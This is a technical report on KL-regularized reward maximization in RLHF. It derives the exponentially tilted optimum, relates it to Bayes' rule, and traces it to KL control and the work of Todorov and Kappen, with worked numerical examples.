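# KL-regularized reward maximization as Bayesian inference: the exponentially tilted optimum and its control-as-inference derivations

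## Reward, base model and KL penalty

KL-regularized reward maximization adjusts a language model after its initial training. Developers assign a number, the reward, to each response the model produces, then train the model to increase its average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This objective is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the KL penalty the most popular way of restraining the training in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

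Unlike most training objectives, this one has a simple exact solution. The optimal probability of each response is the base model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This closely resembles Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs given evidence.

### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these next-token probabilities, so a response whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 has probability 0.05. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) defines the model this way. It uses a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of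 50,257 tokens, and some of its tasks require continuing a passage by 24 tokens. There are about 10¹¹³ such continuations, too many to list, but a computer can easily sample one from the model or calculate the probability of any particular one.

Most of what follows treats a response as a whole and sets aside its token-by-token generation. For a fixed prompt, a model is a distribution π that gives each complete response y a probability π(y). In reinforcement learning, π is called a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and here the action is the entire response.

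The starting point is the base model π0. Lambert notes that developers most often use a model they have already tuned to follow instructions, rather than one that has only been pretrained. In the theory, π can be any distribution over responses, including those that no actual network could represent.

### Where the reward comes from

A formula for a good answer is hard to write, so developers learn one from human choices. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people could not give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores. Instead, they showed each labeler four responses to the same prompt and asked which was best. They used these choices to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number r(y). The training used 5,000 choices for stylistic tasks and 60,000 for summarization.

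The training rests on an assumption about how people choose. It takes the probability that a labeler picks a response to be proportional to exp(r(y)), and it adjusts r until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. With only two responses on offer, this becomes the Bradley–Terry model, a classical model of paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))).

A reward gap of 1 means that the better response wins about 73% of comparisons, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The formula depends only on this gap. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A reward of zero therefore has no special meaning.

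Human choices are also noisy. When Ziegler and his co-authors labeled the same four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on positive sentiment and 46% on summaries. A learned reward is an estimate of what people would choose, and it is least reliable for responses unlike any the labelers saw.

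In other settings, a program computes the reward, for instance by checking whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) uses the same objective for both cases and changes only the source of r.

### What reward alone would do

A small example shows why developers do not simply maximize the reward. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

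| Response | Base probability π0 | Reward r |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 |

The base model's average reward is 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.35. Moving probability from A or B to C always raises the average, so the maximum is 2, reached when C has all the probability. The same reasoning applies to any number of responses, because an average can't exceed its largest term and equals it only when all the probability is on responses with the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any split among them is equally good.

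Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome "distribution collapse". They separate it from the problem of a faulty reward. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly and C were the best response, a developer would rarely want a model that could produce only C. They allow that for a task such as translation one might care only about the single best output, though even there a full distribution is useful as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

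### Measuring the departure from the base model

The KL divergence from π0 to π is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π0(y) ).

The sum runs over all responses, and the logarithm is natural, so the divergence is in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping π and π0 generally changes its value, so it is not a true distance.

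For the model that always answers C, the sum has one term, ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. The KL divergence would be ln 4, about 1.4 nats, for always answering B, and only 0.36 for always answering A, because the base model already answers A most of the time. The rarer a response is under the base model, the larger the KL divergence of a model that always gives it. If π0 gave a response probability zero, any model that produced it with probability above zero would have infinite KL divergence.

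Restricting the base model to a set of responses, while keeping their relative probabilities, gives a KL divergence equal to the logarithm of one over the set's total probability under the base model. Ziegler and colleagues tuned their training to reach a divergence of 6 nats for vividly descriptive continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones. A divergence of 6 nats corresponds to restricting the base model to a set of continuations when it would produce one from the set about once in 400 attempts. For 10 nats, it would do so about once in 22,000 attempts.

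### The objective

Putting the two quantities together gives the objective:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π0).

E_π means the average over responses drawn from π, and β is the KL coefficient, a positive number that sets how many units of reward are subtracted per nat of divergence. Because the KL divergence is also an average over π, the objective equals the average of a modified reward, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π0(y)). Training code uses this form. It draws a response from the model in training, computes the response's log-probability under both models, and subtracts β times the difference from the reward.

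Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep some randomness in the model's output and to hold the model within the range where the learned reward is valid. In their style tasks, they also rely on it for coherence and topicality, which they did not ask labelers to judge. Lambert reports that models trained too far in pursuit of reward repeat text, switch languages or give wildly wrong answers at the end of readable reasoning.

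At β = 1 the penalty reverses the verdict on C. Always answering C scores 2 − 3.0, or about −1, which is worse than leaving the base model as it was and scoring 0.35. A lower price changes this: at β = 0.5 the all-C model scores 0.50 and beats the base model. Neither of these extremes is the best available, though. Writing π* for the distribution that maximizes J, the solution is

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,  where Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β).

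A short calculation with a Lagrange multiplier proves this. The factor exp(r(y)/β) tilts the base model toward higher rewards, which is why π* is called the tilted optimum. The partition function Z is the average of that factor under the base model, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one.

For the three responses at β = 1, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which add up to Z = 1.75. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of about 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21.

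| Model | A, B, C | Average reward | KL from π0 | J at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Always C | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| Tilted optimum | 0.40, 0.39, 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

The tilted optimum more than doubles the average reward, at a KL divergence of a quarter of a nat from the base model. Response C becomes about four times as likely as under the base model, and A narrowly remains the most common response. The arbitrary zero of the reward scale does not affect π* either, because adding a constant c to all three rewards multiplies every numerator and Z by exp(c/β).

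Ziegler and colleagues stated this formula in 2019 and used it to check how close training came to the optimum. In one experiment they replaced human judgement with a known reward, the output of a classifier for positive reviews. They could then estimate the best achievable reward by drawing many continuations from the base model and weighting each by exp(r/β). A model they trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, was still well short of that optimum after two million continuations, though further training largely closed the gap. They could make the comparison only at modest divergences, because at larger ones the sampling took too much compute. Fan adds that many practical algorithms optimize substitutes for J. A deployed model may therefore differ from the optimum that the formula describes.

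### The resemblance to Bayes' rule

Suppose a lamp goes out. From experience, the owner puts the probability of a dead bulb at 0.70, a blown fuse at 0.25 and a power cut at 0.05. These are the prior probabilities, held before looking any further. The owner then finds that the lamp in the next room does not work either. If the cause is a dead bulb, this second failure is a coincidence with a probability of, say, 0.02. If it is a blown fuse, the probability is 0.40, because the two rooms may share a circuit. If it is a power cut, the probability is 1. These three probabilities of the observation, one under each explanation, are the likelihoods.

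Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, giving 0.014, 0.10 and 0.05. Their sum, 0.164, is the evidence, the overall probability of finding the second lamp dead. Dividing by it gives the posterior probabilities, the revised beliefs: about 0.09 for the bulb, 0.61 for the fuse and 0.30 for the power cut. In symbols, with h for an explanation and d for the observation,

P(h | d) = P(h) P(d | h) / P(d).

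The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model corresponding to the prior, exp(r/β) to the likelihood, Z to the evidence, and π* to the posterior. Korbak and colleagues argue that fitting a language model to human preferences is a problem of Bayesian inference. Fan is more cautious, calling π* a "generalized Bayes update" and exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood.

Caution is needed because the lamp's owner saw something, and each likelihood was the probability of seeing it, whereas nobody training a language model has observed an event that response C makes 7.39 times as probable as response A does. The reward is a score from a network or a checker, and the developer picks β. Lowering every reward by 2 would bring the three factors down to at most 1, so they could be read as probabilities, but we still would not know what they were probabilities of. Any two distributions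 that put weight on the same responses differ by some set of factors, so multiplying and rescaling cannot by itself make an operation Bayesian. In what sense, then, is π* a Bayesian update of the base model, and what is the observation?

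## Deriving the closed-form optimum

The proof that π* is the best policy is ordinary constrained maximization and doesn't use Bayes' rule. Papers on language-model training give it in two forms. One introduces a Lagrange multiplier and solves for the probabilities. The other rewrites the objective until the best policy is obvious. The second is more useful because it also shows how much worse any other policy does. It recasts the problem as getting close to a fixed target distribution, and the comparison with Bayesian inference largely depends on this step.

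### Solving with a Lagrange multiplier

The unknowns are the probabilities π(y), one for each response, and they have to sum to one. A Lagrange multiplier is the standard device for such a constraint. It adds to the objective a new variable λ, multiplied by the amount by which the constraint fails, and then one looks for a point where a small change in any variable leaves the total unchanged. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, a paper on tailoring language models to individual users, write the derivation out in full. For a fixed prompt, the function is

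L = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π0(y) ) + λ ( Σ π(y) − 1 ).

Differentiating with respect to a single π(y) produces r(y) from the reward, −β ( ln(π(y)/π0(y)) + 1 ) from the penalty, and λ from the constraint. Setting the total to zero and rearranging gives

r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π0(y) ) = β − λ.

The left side is the modified reward that training code averages, and the right side does not depend on y. So at the optimum every response has the same modified reward. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a response with a lower modified reward to one with a higher modified reward would raise J.

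Solving for π(y) gives π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) times a factor that is the same for every response. The probabilities sum to one, so that factor must be 1/Z, which gives the formula for π*. The modified reward is then β ln Z for every response. In the three-response example at β = 1, Z is 1.749, so all three modified rewards equal ln Z, or 0.559. Response A has a reward of 0, and the KL term adds 0.559 because the optimum gives A less often than the base model does. The KL term subtracts 0.441 from B's reward of 1 and 1.441 from C's reward of 2.

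A point where the slopes vanish could be a minimum or a saddle, so the proof also uses the strict concavity of J, which means that an even mixture of two different policies always scores more than the average of their scores. The mixture's expected reward is exactly the average of the two policies' expected rewards, so all of the gain comes from the KL term. An identity in Csiszar (1975), *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, implies that the gain is β times the average KL divergence from each of the two policies to their mixture. For example, always answering A scores −0.357 and always answering C scores −0.996, an average of −0.676. A policy that flips a fair coin between A and C scores 0.017, which is higher by ln 2, or 0.693.

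Strict concavity rules out two separate maxima, since their mixture would have a higher value than both. Yu and colleagues state their slope condition only for responses with positive probability, which by itself does not rule out a best policy that gives some response zero probability. Strict concavity excludes this case because all the slopes vanish at π*, which gives positive probability to every response the base model can give, and a concave function cannot have a higher value elsewhere once all its slopes vanish.

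### Rewriting the objective

The other proof starts from the formula. Taking logarithms of it and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / π0(y) ) + β ln Z.

Substituting this into the modified reward makes π0 cancel, leaving β ln Z − β ln(π(y)/π*(y)). Averaging over responses drawn from π then gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The equation holds for every policy π with finite averages. The term β ln Z does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the formula this way in a few lines, without differentiation.

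KL divergence is never negative because the function x ln x − x + 1 is zero at x = 1 and positive at every other x ≥ 0. If x = π(y)/π*(y) and y is drawn from π*, the average of x ln x is KL(π‖π*) and the average of x is 1. The average of the whole function is therefore KL(π‖π*) − 1 + 1 = KL(π‖π*), and it cannot be negative because the function never is.

The rewriting does have one drawback, which is that it needs the answer in advance. A reader who did not know the formula would find it with the Lagrange multiplier and only then check it this way. But the check yields two facts that the Lagrange proof leaves for further work. The first is the optimal value:

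max over π of { E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0) } = β ln Z.

This is the Gibbs variational principle. The second is the shortfall of any other policy, J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*).

| Policy | J at β = 1 | Shortfall, KL(π‖π*) |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted optimum (0.400, 0.389, 0.211) | 0.559 | 0 |
| Base model | 0.350 | 0.209 |
| Always A | −0.357 | 0.916 |
| Always B | −0.386 | 0.945 |
| Always C | −0.996 | 1.555 |

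The optimum's value, 0.811 − 0.252 = 0.559, is ln Z. For the policy that always answers C, the divergence from π* has a single term, ln(1/0.211), or 1.555. Subtracting that from 0.559 gives −0.996, which matches the direct calculation, 2 − ln 20. The base model scores 0.209 below the optimum, which is the most that training could gain in this example.

The identity holds for policies a network can represent as well as for idealized ones. If no setting of the network's weights reproduces π*, maximizing J over the possible settings selects the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π*). Variational inference selects an approximation to a posterior in the same way.

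The value β ln Z depends only on the base model and the reward, so in principle a developer can estimate it before any training by sampling from the base model and averaging exp(r/β). The estimate is unreliable when much of Z comes from rare responses. In the example, C accounts for 0.37 of the total of 1.75, but more than a third of twenty-sample batches from the base model would contain no C, and the estimate from such a batch would be about 1.45. With larger rewards or smaller β, more of Z comes from responses that the base model almost never gives. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this difficulty at larger divergences.

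Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β ln Z. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the unknown ln Z cancels. Yu and colleagues describe how direct preference optimization uses this to avoid training a separate reward model. It adjusts the policy until the reward differences implied by the policy's own probabilities fit the recorded human choices.

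### The cost of a wrong reward

The shortfall identity quantifies what is lost by training against the wrong reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the common case in which the true reward, such as a physician's review of a drafted clinical note, is too expensive to collect at scale, and developers train against a cheap substitute, such as another model's score. The paper calls the shortfall under the true reward the regret. Its β is the inverse of the coefficient used here, and what follows is converted to this report's convention.

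Suppose the reward model gives C a reward of 3 when the true reward is 2. The tilted optimum for the mistaken reward has probabilities of about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. Its true average reward is 1.13, higher than the 0.81 of π*, but its KL divergence from the base model is 0.68 nats, so its true J is 0.447 and its regret is 0.112. If the reward model instead gave C a reward of 4, C would have a probability of 66% and the regret would be 0.474. That is more than twice the base model's regret, so by this objective the developer would do better to keep the base model.

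The base model gives C one time in twenty, so a developer who checked the reward model on the base model's typical output would see little wrong. The trained model gives C 42 or 66 times in a hundred, and the regret depends on those frequencies. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that the regret is at most 1/(2β) times the variance of the reward error on the responses that experts checked, times a coverage factor. That factor is the largest ratio of a response's probability under a tilted policy to its probability of being checked, over all policies tilted by rewards between the mistaken one and the true one. With C rated at 3 and the checks drawn from the base model, the variance is 0.0475, the coverage factor is 8.4 and the bound is 0.20, while the actual regret is 0.112. They use the bound to choose which outputs experts should label, favoring responses that are rare now but could become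 common after training.

### When the optimum exists

Both proofs divide by Z, so Z must be finite. It always is for an actual language model. A fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many responses, so Z is a finite sum of finite terms. If responses can be arbitrarily long, Z is still finite as long as the reward has an upper bound, which Fan assumes.

Suppose a base model stops after each token with probability one half, so that it writes exactly n tokens with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the reward is 1 per token. A policy that always writes n tokens, and otherwise follows the base model, earns a reward of n at a KL divergence of n ln 2, or about 0.693n. At β = 1, its reward minus β times the KL divergence is about 0.307n, which grows without limit as n grows, so there is no best policy, and Z is infinite. At β = 2, Z is about 4.7 and the optimum exists.

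*The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026), a paper on optimal transport, states that the average absolute value of the reward under the tilted distribution must be finite, in addition to Z. For example, let the base probability of n tokens be proportional to exp(−n)/n², again with a reward of 1 per token and β = 1. The tilt cancels the exponential and leaves probabilities proportional to 1/n². These have a finite sum, so the formula gives a valid distribution, but its average length is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. The average reward and the KL divergence are then both infinite, so J(π*) is undefined. Cutting π* off at some maximum length gives policies whose scores come arbitrarily close to ln Z, but no policy reaches it.

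Both cases are artificial. Limits of this kind matter more for theories in which a reward model's errors have heavy tails.

### One identity for the penalty and the constraint

The penalty β is one way to keep a policy near the base model π0. Another is to fix a target average reward, say 0.811, and find the policy that reaches it with the least KL divergence from π0. That policy is the information projection of π0 onto the set of policies with the target average. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the solutions to both problems from a single equation.

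Consider the whole family of distributions that tilting the base model by r can produce. For a number λ, let p_λ(y) = π0(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z_λ, where Z_λ is the sum that normalizes it. The base model is the member with λ = 0, and π* is the member with λ = 1/β. Dymetman's identity compares how far an arbitrary policy q lies from any two members:

KL(q‖p_λ₂) − KL(q‖p_λ₁) = ln Z_λ₂ − ln Z_λ₁ + (λ₁ − λ₂) E_q[r].

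In the proof, the ln q terms on the left side cancel, leaving the average under q of ln(p_λ₁/p_λ₂). Both p_λ₁ and p_λ₂ have the form of π0 times an exponential in r, so π0 cancels and the logarithm is a constant plus a multiple of the reward. The same argument works for several features in place of one reward, with λ and r as vectors.

Setting λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 1/β gives KL(q‖π*) − KL(q‖π0) = ln Z − E_q[r]/β. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives the rewritten objective, J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖π*), from which the Gibbs variational principle follows. For the policy that always answers C, the left side of the first equation is 1.555 − 2.996 and the right side is 0.559 − 2, both equal to −1.441.

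The information projection comes from the same equation. Its right side depends on q only through the average reward, so it has the same value for every policy whose average reward equals that of π*, including π* itself. Equating the two cases gives

KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖π*) + KL(π*‖π0).

The divergence of q from the base model therefore exceeds that of π* by KL(q‖π*), so π* is the unique closest policy to the base model with that average reward. The relation resembles Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergences in place of squared lengths. For example, a policy that never answers B and answers C 40.6% of the time has the same average reward as π*, 0.811. Its divergence from the base model is 0.752 nats, against 0.252 for π*, and the difference, 0.500, is its divergence from π*.

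So the penalty at β = 1 and the target of 0.811 give the same policy. Dymetman also shows that, with finitely many responses, every average strictly between the lowest and highest reward is matched by some λ. In the example, these are the averages between 0 and 2, and those above the base model's 0.35 correspond to positive values of β.

The note allows infinitely many responses, so its claim that π* attains the maximum whenever Z is finite is slightly too strong. In the example with probabilities proportional to 1/n², Z is finite, but π* has infinite average reward and falls outside the set of policies over which the note maximizes. The result for finitely many responses is unaffected.

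### Gibbs, Donsker and Varadhan, and Csiszar

In *The Gibbs variational principle and the Donsker-Varadhan lemma*, Rodríguez Gálvez notes that authors often trace the principle to a theorem in J. Willard Gibbs's 1902 book on statistical mechanics, and admits to having struggled with the original argument. Gibbs was studying an ensemble, a large imaginary collection of copies of one physical system spread over its possible states. According to the theorem, the ensemble average of log(probability) + energy/Θ, where the constant Θ corresponds to temperature, is smallest when the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−energy/Θ).

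Replacing energy with minus the reward and Θ with β turns Gibbs's minimum into the maximum of E_π[r] − β E_π[ln π]. Up to a constant, this is J for a base model that gives every response the same probability. Gibbs also stated a version in which an arbitrary function F of the state replaces energy divided by Θ. The average of the log-probability plus F is then smallest for the distribution that makes this sum constant. Setting F(y) = −r(y)/β − ln π0(y) gives the KL-regularized problem for any base model, and the constant sum means that every response has the same modified reward. The proof relies on x ln x − x + 1 never being negative. A neighboring theorem, the physical version of the information projection, holds the average energy fixed and gives the same exponential form.

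In 1975 Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan proved the counterpart that now carries their names. Gibbs's principle fixes the reward and searches over distributions. Theirs fixes two distributions and searches over rewards:

KL(π‖π0) = sup over r of { E_π[r] − ln E_π0[exp(r)] }.

Here sup means the least upper bound. According to Rodríguez Gálvez, Donsker and Varadhan originally wrote the formula with a function u = exp(r) that stays between two positive constants. Their proof first shows that no u gives a value above the divergence. It then approaches the divergence by setting u to the ratio π/π0, clipped to between 1/n and n, and letting n grow. With π set to the tilted optimum of the example, the original reward attains the bound, giving 0.811 − 0.559 = 0.252. Rating C at 3 instead gives only 0.154. Any reward therefore gives a lower bound on the KL divergence. The names are used loosely,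 and *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* gives Donsker and Varadhan's name to the version that searches over distributions.

Csiszar's paper, from the same year, is about geometry. It treats KL divergence as an analogue of squared distance, proves that a suitable closed convex set of distributions always contains a point nearest to a given one, and works out the exponential form of that point when the set consists of distributions with prescribed averages. The abstract makes a point of not using Lagrange multipliers. Most of the results follow from one identity for three distributions. In the present notation, with π, π* and π0, it reads

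KL(π‖π0) − KL(π‖π*) = E_π[ ln( π*(y) / π0(y) ) ].

Substituting ln(π*/π0) = r/β − ln Z into this identity gives the shortfall identity. Csiszar also shows, with an example on the unit interval, that the Pythagorean equality can fail when there are infinitely many constraints. It holds when there are finitely many, as when the only constraint is on the average reward.

Dymetman remarks that the identity for arbitrary q, which holds even when q is outside the tilted family, seems hard to find in the literature. Csiszar's 1975 identity already allows an arbitrary distribution in that position, and substituting two members of the family into it gives Dymetman's equation. The contribution of the 2026 note is to show how many results, usually proved separately, follow from this identity alone.

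Papers on language models tend to credit much more recent work. Yu and colleagues attribute the formula to the 2023 paper that introduced direct preference optimization, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* attributes it to a 2018 paper by Sergey Levine. Dymetman thinks language-model researchers largely rediscovered a result that control theorists had derived between 2005 and 2007.

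## Origins in KL control and maximum-entropy methods

Hilbert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov independently arrived at the exponential tilt while working on optimal control, the problem of steering a partly random system to minimize its expected total cost. Todorov's version is closer to the language-model objective because it has discrete states and measures control by KL divergence.

### Todorov's linearly solvable problems

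Control theorists usually describe such a system as a Markov decision problem. The system is always in one of a set of states, and the controller's choice of action sets the immediate cost and the probabilities of the next state. The cost-to-go v(i) is the expected total cost from state i onward under optimal control. According to the Bellman equation, v(i) is the minimum over actions of the immediate cost plus the expected cost-to-go of the next state. This minimization makes the equation hard to solve, because a program has to search the available actions at every state.

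In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov lets the controller choose transition probabilities directly instead of picking from a fixed set of actions. Without control, the system moves from state i to state j with probability p(j|i), called the passive dynamics. The controller can replace these with any probabilities u(j|i) that give zero probability to moves the passive dynamics rule out. The cost at each step is a state cost q(i) plus the KL divergence of u from p. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* that without the KL term, the controller would always jump to the next state with the lowest cost. A language model trained on reward alone collapses onto its highest-reward response for the same reason.

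The Bellman equation becomes

v(i) = min over u of { q(i) + KL( u(·|i) ‖ p(·|i) ) + Σ u(j|i) v(j) }.

Apart from the fixed cost q(i), this is the KL-regularized objective with its sign reversed. The passive dynamics take the place of the base model, −v(j) is the reward and β is 1. Todorov solves it with a Lagrange multiplier and gets the tilted form:

u*(j|i) = p(j|i) exp(−v(j)) / Σ p(k|i) exp(−v(k)).

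Suppose the current state has zero cost and leads to one of two final states, which have costs 2 and 0 and passive probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The factors exp(−v) are 0.135 and 1. Multiplying them by the passive probabilities gives 0.122 and 0.100, which sum to 0.222. The controlled probabilities are therefore 0.549 and 0.451, and the cost-to-go is −ln 0.222, or 1.506. This consists of an expected final-state cost of 1.098 and a KL penalty of 0.408. Following the passive dynamics would give a total cost of 1.8, and forcing the system into the zero-cost final state would give ln 10, or 2.303.

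Todorov also describes the KL charge as a set of payments. Before each move, the controller sets a price of ln(u(j|i)/p(j|i)) for every possible next state j, then pays the price of the state that comes up. In the example, the price is 1.506 for the free state and −0.494 for the costly one, where a negative price means the controller receives money. The price plus the state's cost is 1.506 whichever state comes up. Similarly, every response has the same modified reward at the language-model optimum.

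Putting the best control back into the Bellman equation removes the minimum and leaves v(i) = q(i) − ln Σ p(j|i) exp(−v(j)). Todorov then changes variables to z(i) = exp(−v(i)), which turns the logarithm and the exponentials into a plain weighted sum:

z(i) = exp(−q(i)) Σ p(j|i) z(j), or z = GPz in matrix form.

Here P is the table of passive probabilities and G is a diagonal matrix with entries exp(−q(i)). The equation is linear even when the system can return to a state it has already visited. For example, if a state costs 1 per visit, the system passively stays or leaves with probability 0.5 each, and no cost follows leaving, then z = 0.368 × (0.5z + 0.5), so z is 0.225 and the cost-to-go is 1.49. The best control raises the chance of leaving from 0.5 to 0.82. For large problems, Todorov starts with z = 1 everywhere and multiplies by GP until the values converge. In simulations on random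 problems, the number of multiplications did not grow systematically with the number of states.

The one-step formula also determines the probability of a whole path. Since Σ p(k|i) z(k) equals z(i) exp(q(i)), the z of each intermediate state cancels when the steps are multiplied together. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, state the result. Under the best control, the probability of a path is its passive probability times exp(−total cost), divided by the z of the starting state. This is the formula for π*, with paths in place of responses and z at the start in place of Z. (The same cancellation, run in reverse, splits π* into next-token probabilities.)

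### Shortest paths and Z-learning

Todorov tested the method on small problems. One was to find the shortest path from every node of a network to a destination. Todorov used a random walk along the connections as the passive dynamics and assigned a cost ρ to every step before arrival. As ρ grows, the KL penalty becomes negligible relative to the step costs, and v/ρ approaches the length of the shortest path. Dividing the objective by ρ gives the KL penalty a weight of 1/ρ, which corresponds to β, so the shortest path is the limit as β → 0.

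On a test map with moves to all neighboring cells, ρ = 50 gave the exact path lengths after rounding down. With at most nine possible next cells, forcing a move adds a KL penalty of at most ln 9, about 2.2. This is under 5% of the step cost of 50, so rounding removes the excess on any route of up to 22 steps. At ρ = 1 the estimates were too large but nearly proportional to the correct lengths, with an R² of 0.997. ρ can't be arbitrarily large, because the computer eventually rounds exp(−ρ) to zero. On sparse networks, the running time of the eigenvalue method grows in proportion to the number of points n, compared with n log n for Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method.

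Ordinary decision problems, which have a given set of actions, require an approximation. Todorov chose passive dynamics and state costs so that each action matched one choice of u at the same cost. On a grid with obstacles and random action costs between 1 and 10, the optimal values of the original and approximating problems correlated with an R² of 0.986. Todorov had no theoretical guarantee for this approximation.

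Z-learning estimates z without knowing P. After each observed move from i to j, it shifts the estimate of z(i) a little toward exp(−q(i)) z(j). Todorov compared it with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state, on pairs of problems built to have identical solutions. Both algorithms followed the same random policy, and each had its own tuned learning rate. They converged equally fast on a small grid, but Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one. Dvijotham and Todorov report a larger speed advantage when the dynamics are known. In a standard problem of driving a car over a hill, iterating the linear equation was 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration, the two usual methods. The resulting controllers performed equally well.

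### State cost as the log-likelihood of a measurement

In 1960 Rudolf Kalman showed that, for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the equations for optimal control have the same form as those for estimation, the problem of inferring a system's hidden state from noisy measurements. Todorov's *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008) argues that this correspondence is a by-product of the special case. It pairs the cost-to-go with the estimator's covariance matrix and requires transposing the matrix that moves the system forward, which a nonlinear system doesn't have. Todorov instead paired the cost-to-go with the inverse of the covariance, which generalizes to nonlinear systems.

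In the discrete case the proof compares two recursions. Take a hidden state that moves according to p, and a sensor that reads 0 with probability g(i) when the system is in state i. The probability of reading only zeros from now on, starting from state i, is g(i) times the average of the same probability over the next state. The equation for z is identical, with exp(−q(i)) in place of g(i). The two therefore have the same solution when

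q(i) = −ln g(i),

that is, when the state cost is the negative log-likelihood of the measurement.

We can restate the earlier example as an estimation problem. A robot moves to the left room with probability 0.9 and to the right room with probability 0.1. A sensor reads 0 with probability 0.135 if the robot is on the left, and always reads 0 if it is on the right. If the sensor reads 0, then by Bayes' rule the robot is on the left with probability 0.549 and on the right with probability 0.451. The overall probability of reading 0, called the evidence, is 0.222. The controller's probabilities were the same, and z equals the evidence.

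| KL control | Estimation | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Passive dynamics | Movement of the hidden state | Base model π0 |
| State cost q | −ln likelihood of the measurement | −r/β |
| z of the starting state | Probability of all the measurements | Partition function Z |
| Paths under the best control | Posterior over hidden paths | Tilted optimum π* |

Todorov's theorem is an early and exact form of the claim that reward is a log-likelihood. It is exact because the control and estimation recursions are the same equation, and it requires q ≥ 0 so that exp(−q) can be a probability. The estimation problem in the theorem has sensor readings that are all zero, but the controller has no sensor, and the theorem does not explain why a control problem should have such readings. Later work filled this gap by inventing an event, the optimality variable.

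Todorov also found that, in continuous time, every estimation problem of the usual nonlinear kind has a matching control problem. The converse was shown only for control problems with the right relation between control cost and noise, and Todorov conjectures that the others may have no matching estimation problem. Training a language model with a KL penalty does have one, because training can change every next-token probability and the penalty is a KL divergence.

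The central optimization step is the Gibbs variational principle with costs in place of rewards. Dvijotham and Todorov write that Todorov introduced it into control in 2006 and later learned that others had already used it to characterize the Bayesian posterior.

### Kappen's path integrals

Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005) treats systems that move continuously. In one dimension, the position changes through its own drift, a control u and random noise with variance ν per unit of time, and the control costs ½Ru² per unit of time. Writing the cost-to-go as −λ ln ψ makes the equation for ψ linear if λ = Rν. In several dimensions this condition is restrictive, because control must then cost less in directions with more noise. Kappen traces the logarithmic substitution to Erwin Schrödinger and its first use in control to Wendell Fleming.

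The quadratic cost in this formulation is a KL penalty, though it isn't written as one. A control of size u adds u²/(2ν) nats per unit of time to the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled path distributions, and multiplying this by λ gives the cost ½Ru². So λ is the KL coefficient β. Kappen calls λ a temperature. It depends partly on the physical system's noise, whereas a developer chooses β in language-model training. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) later showed in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* that KL control contains the path-integral method as a special case.

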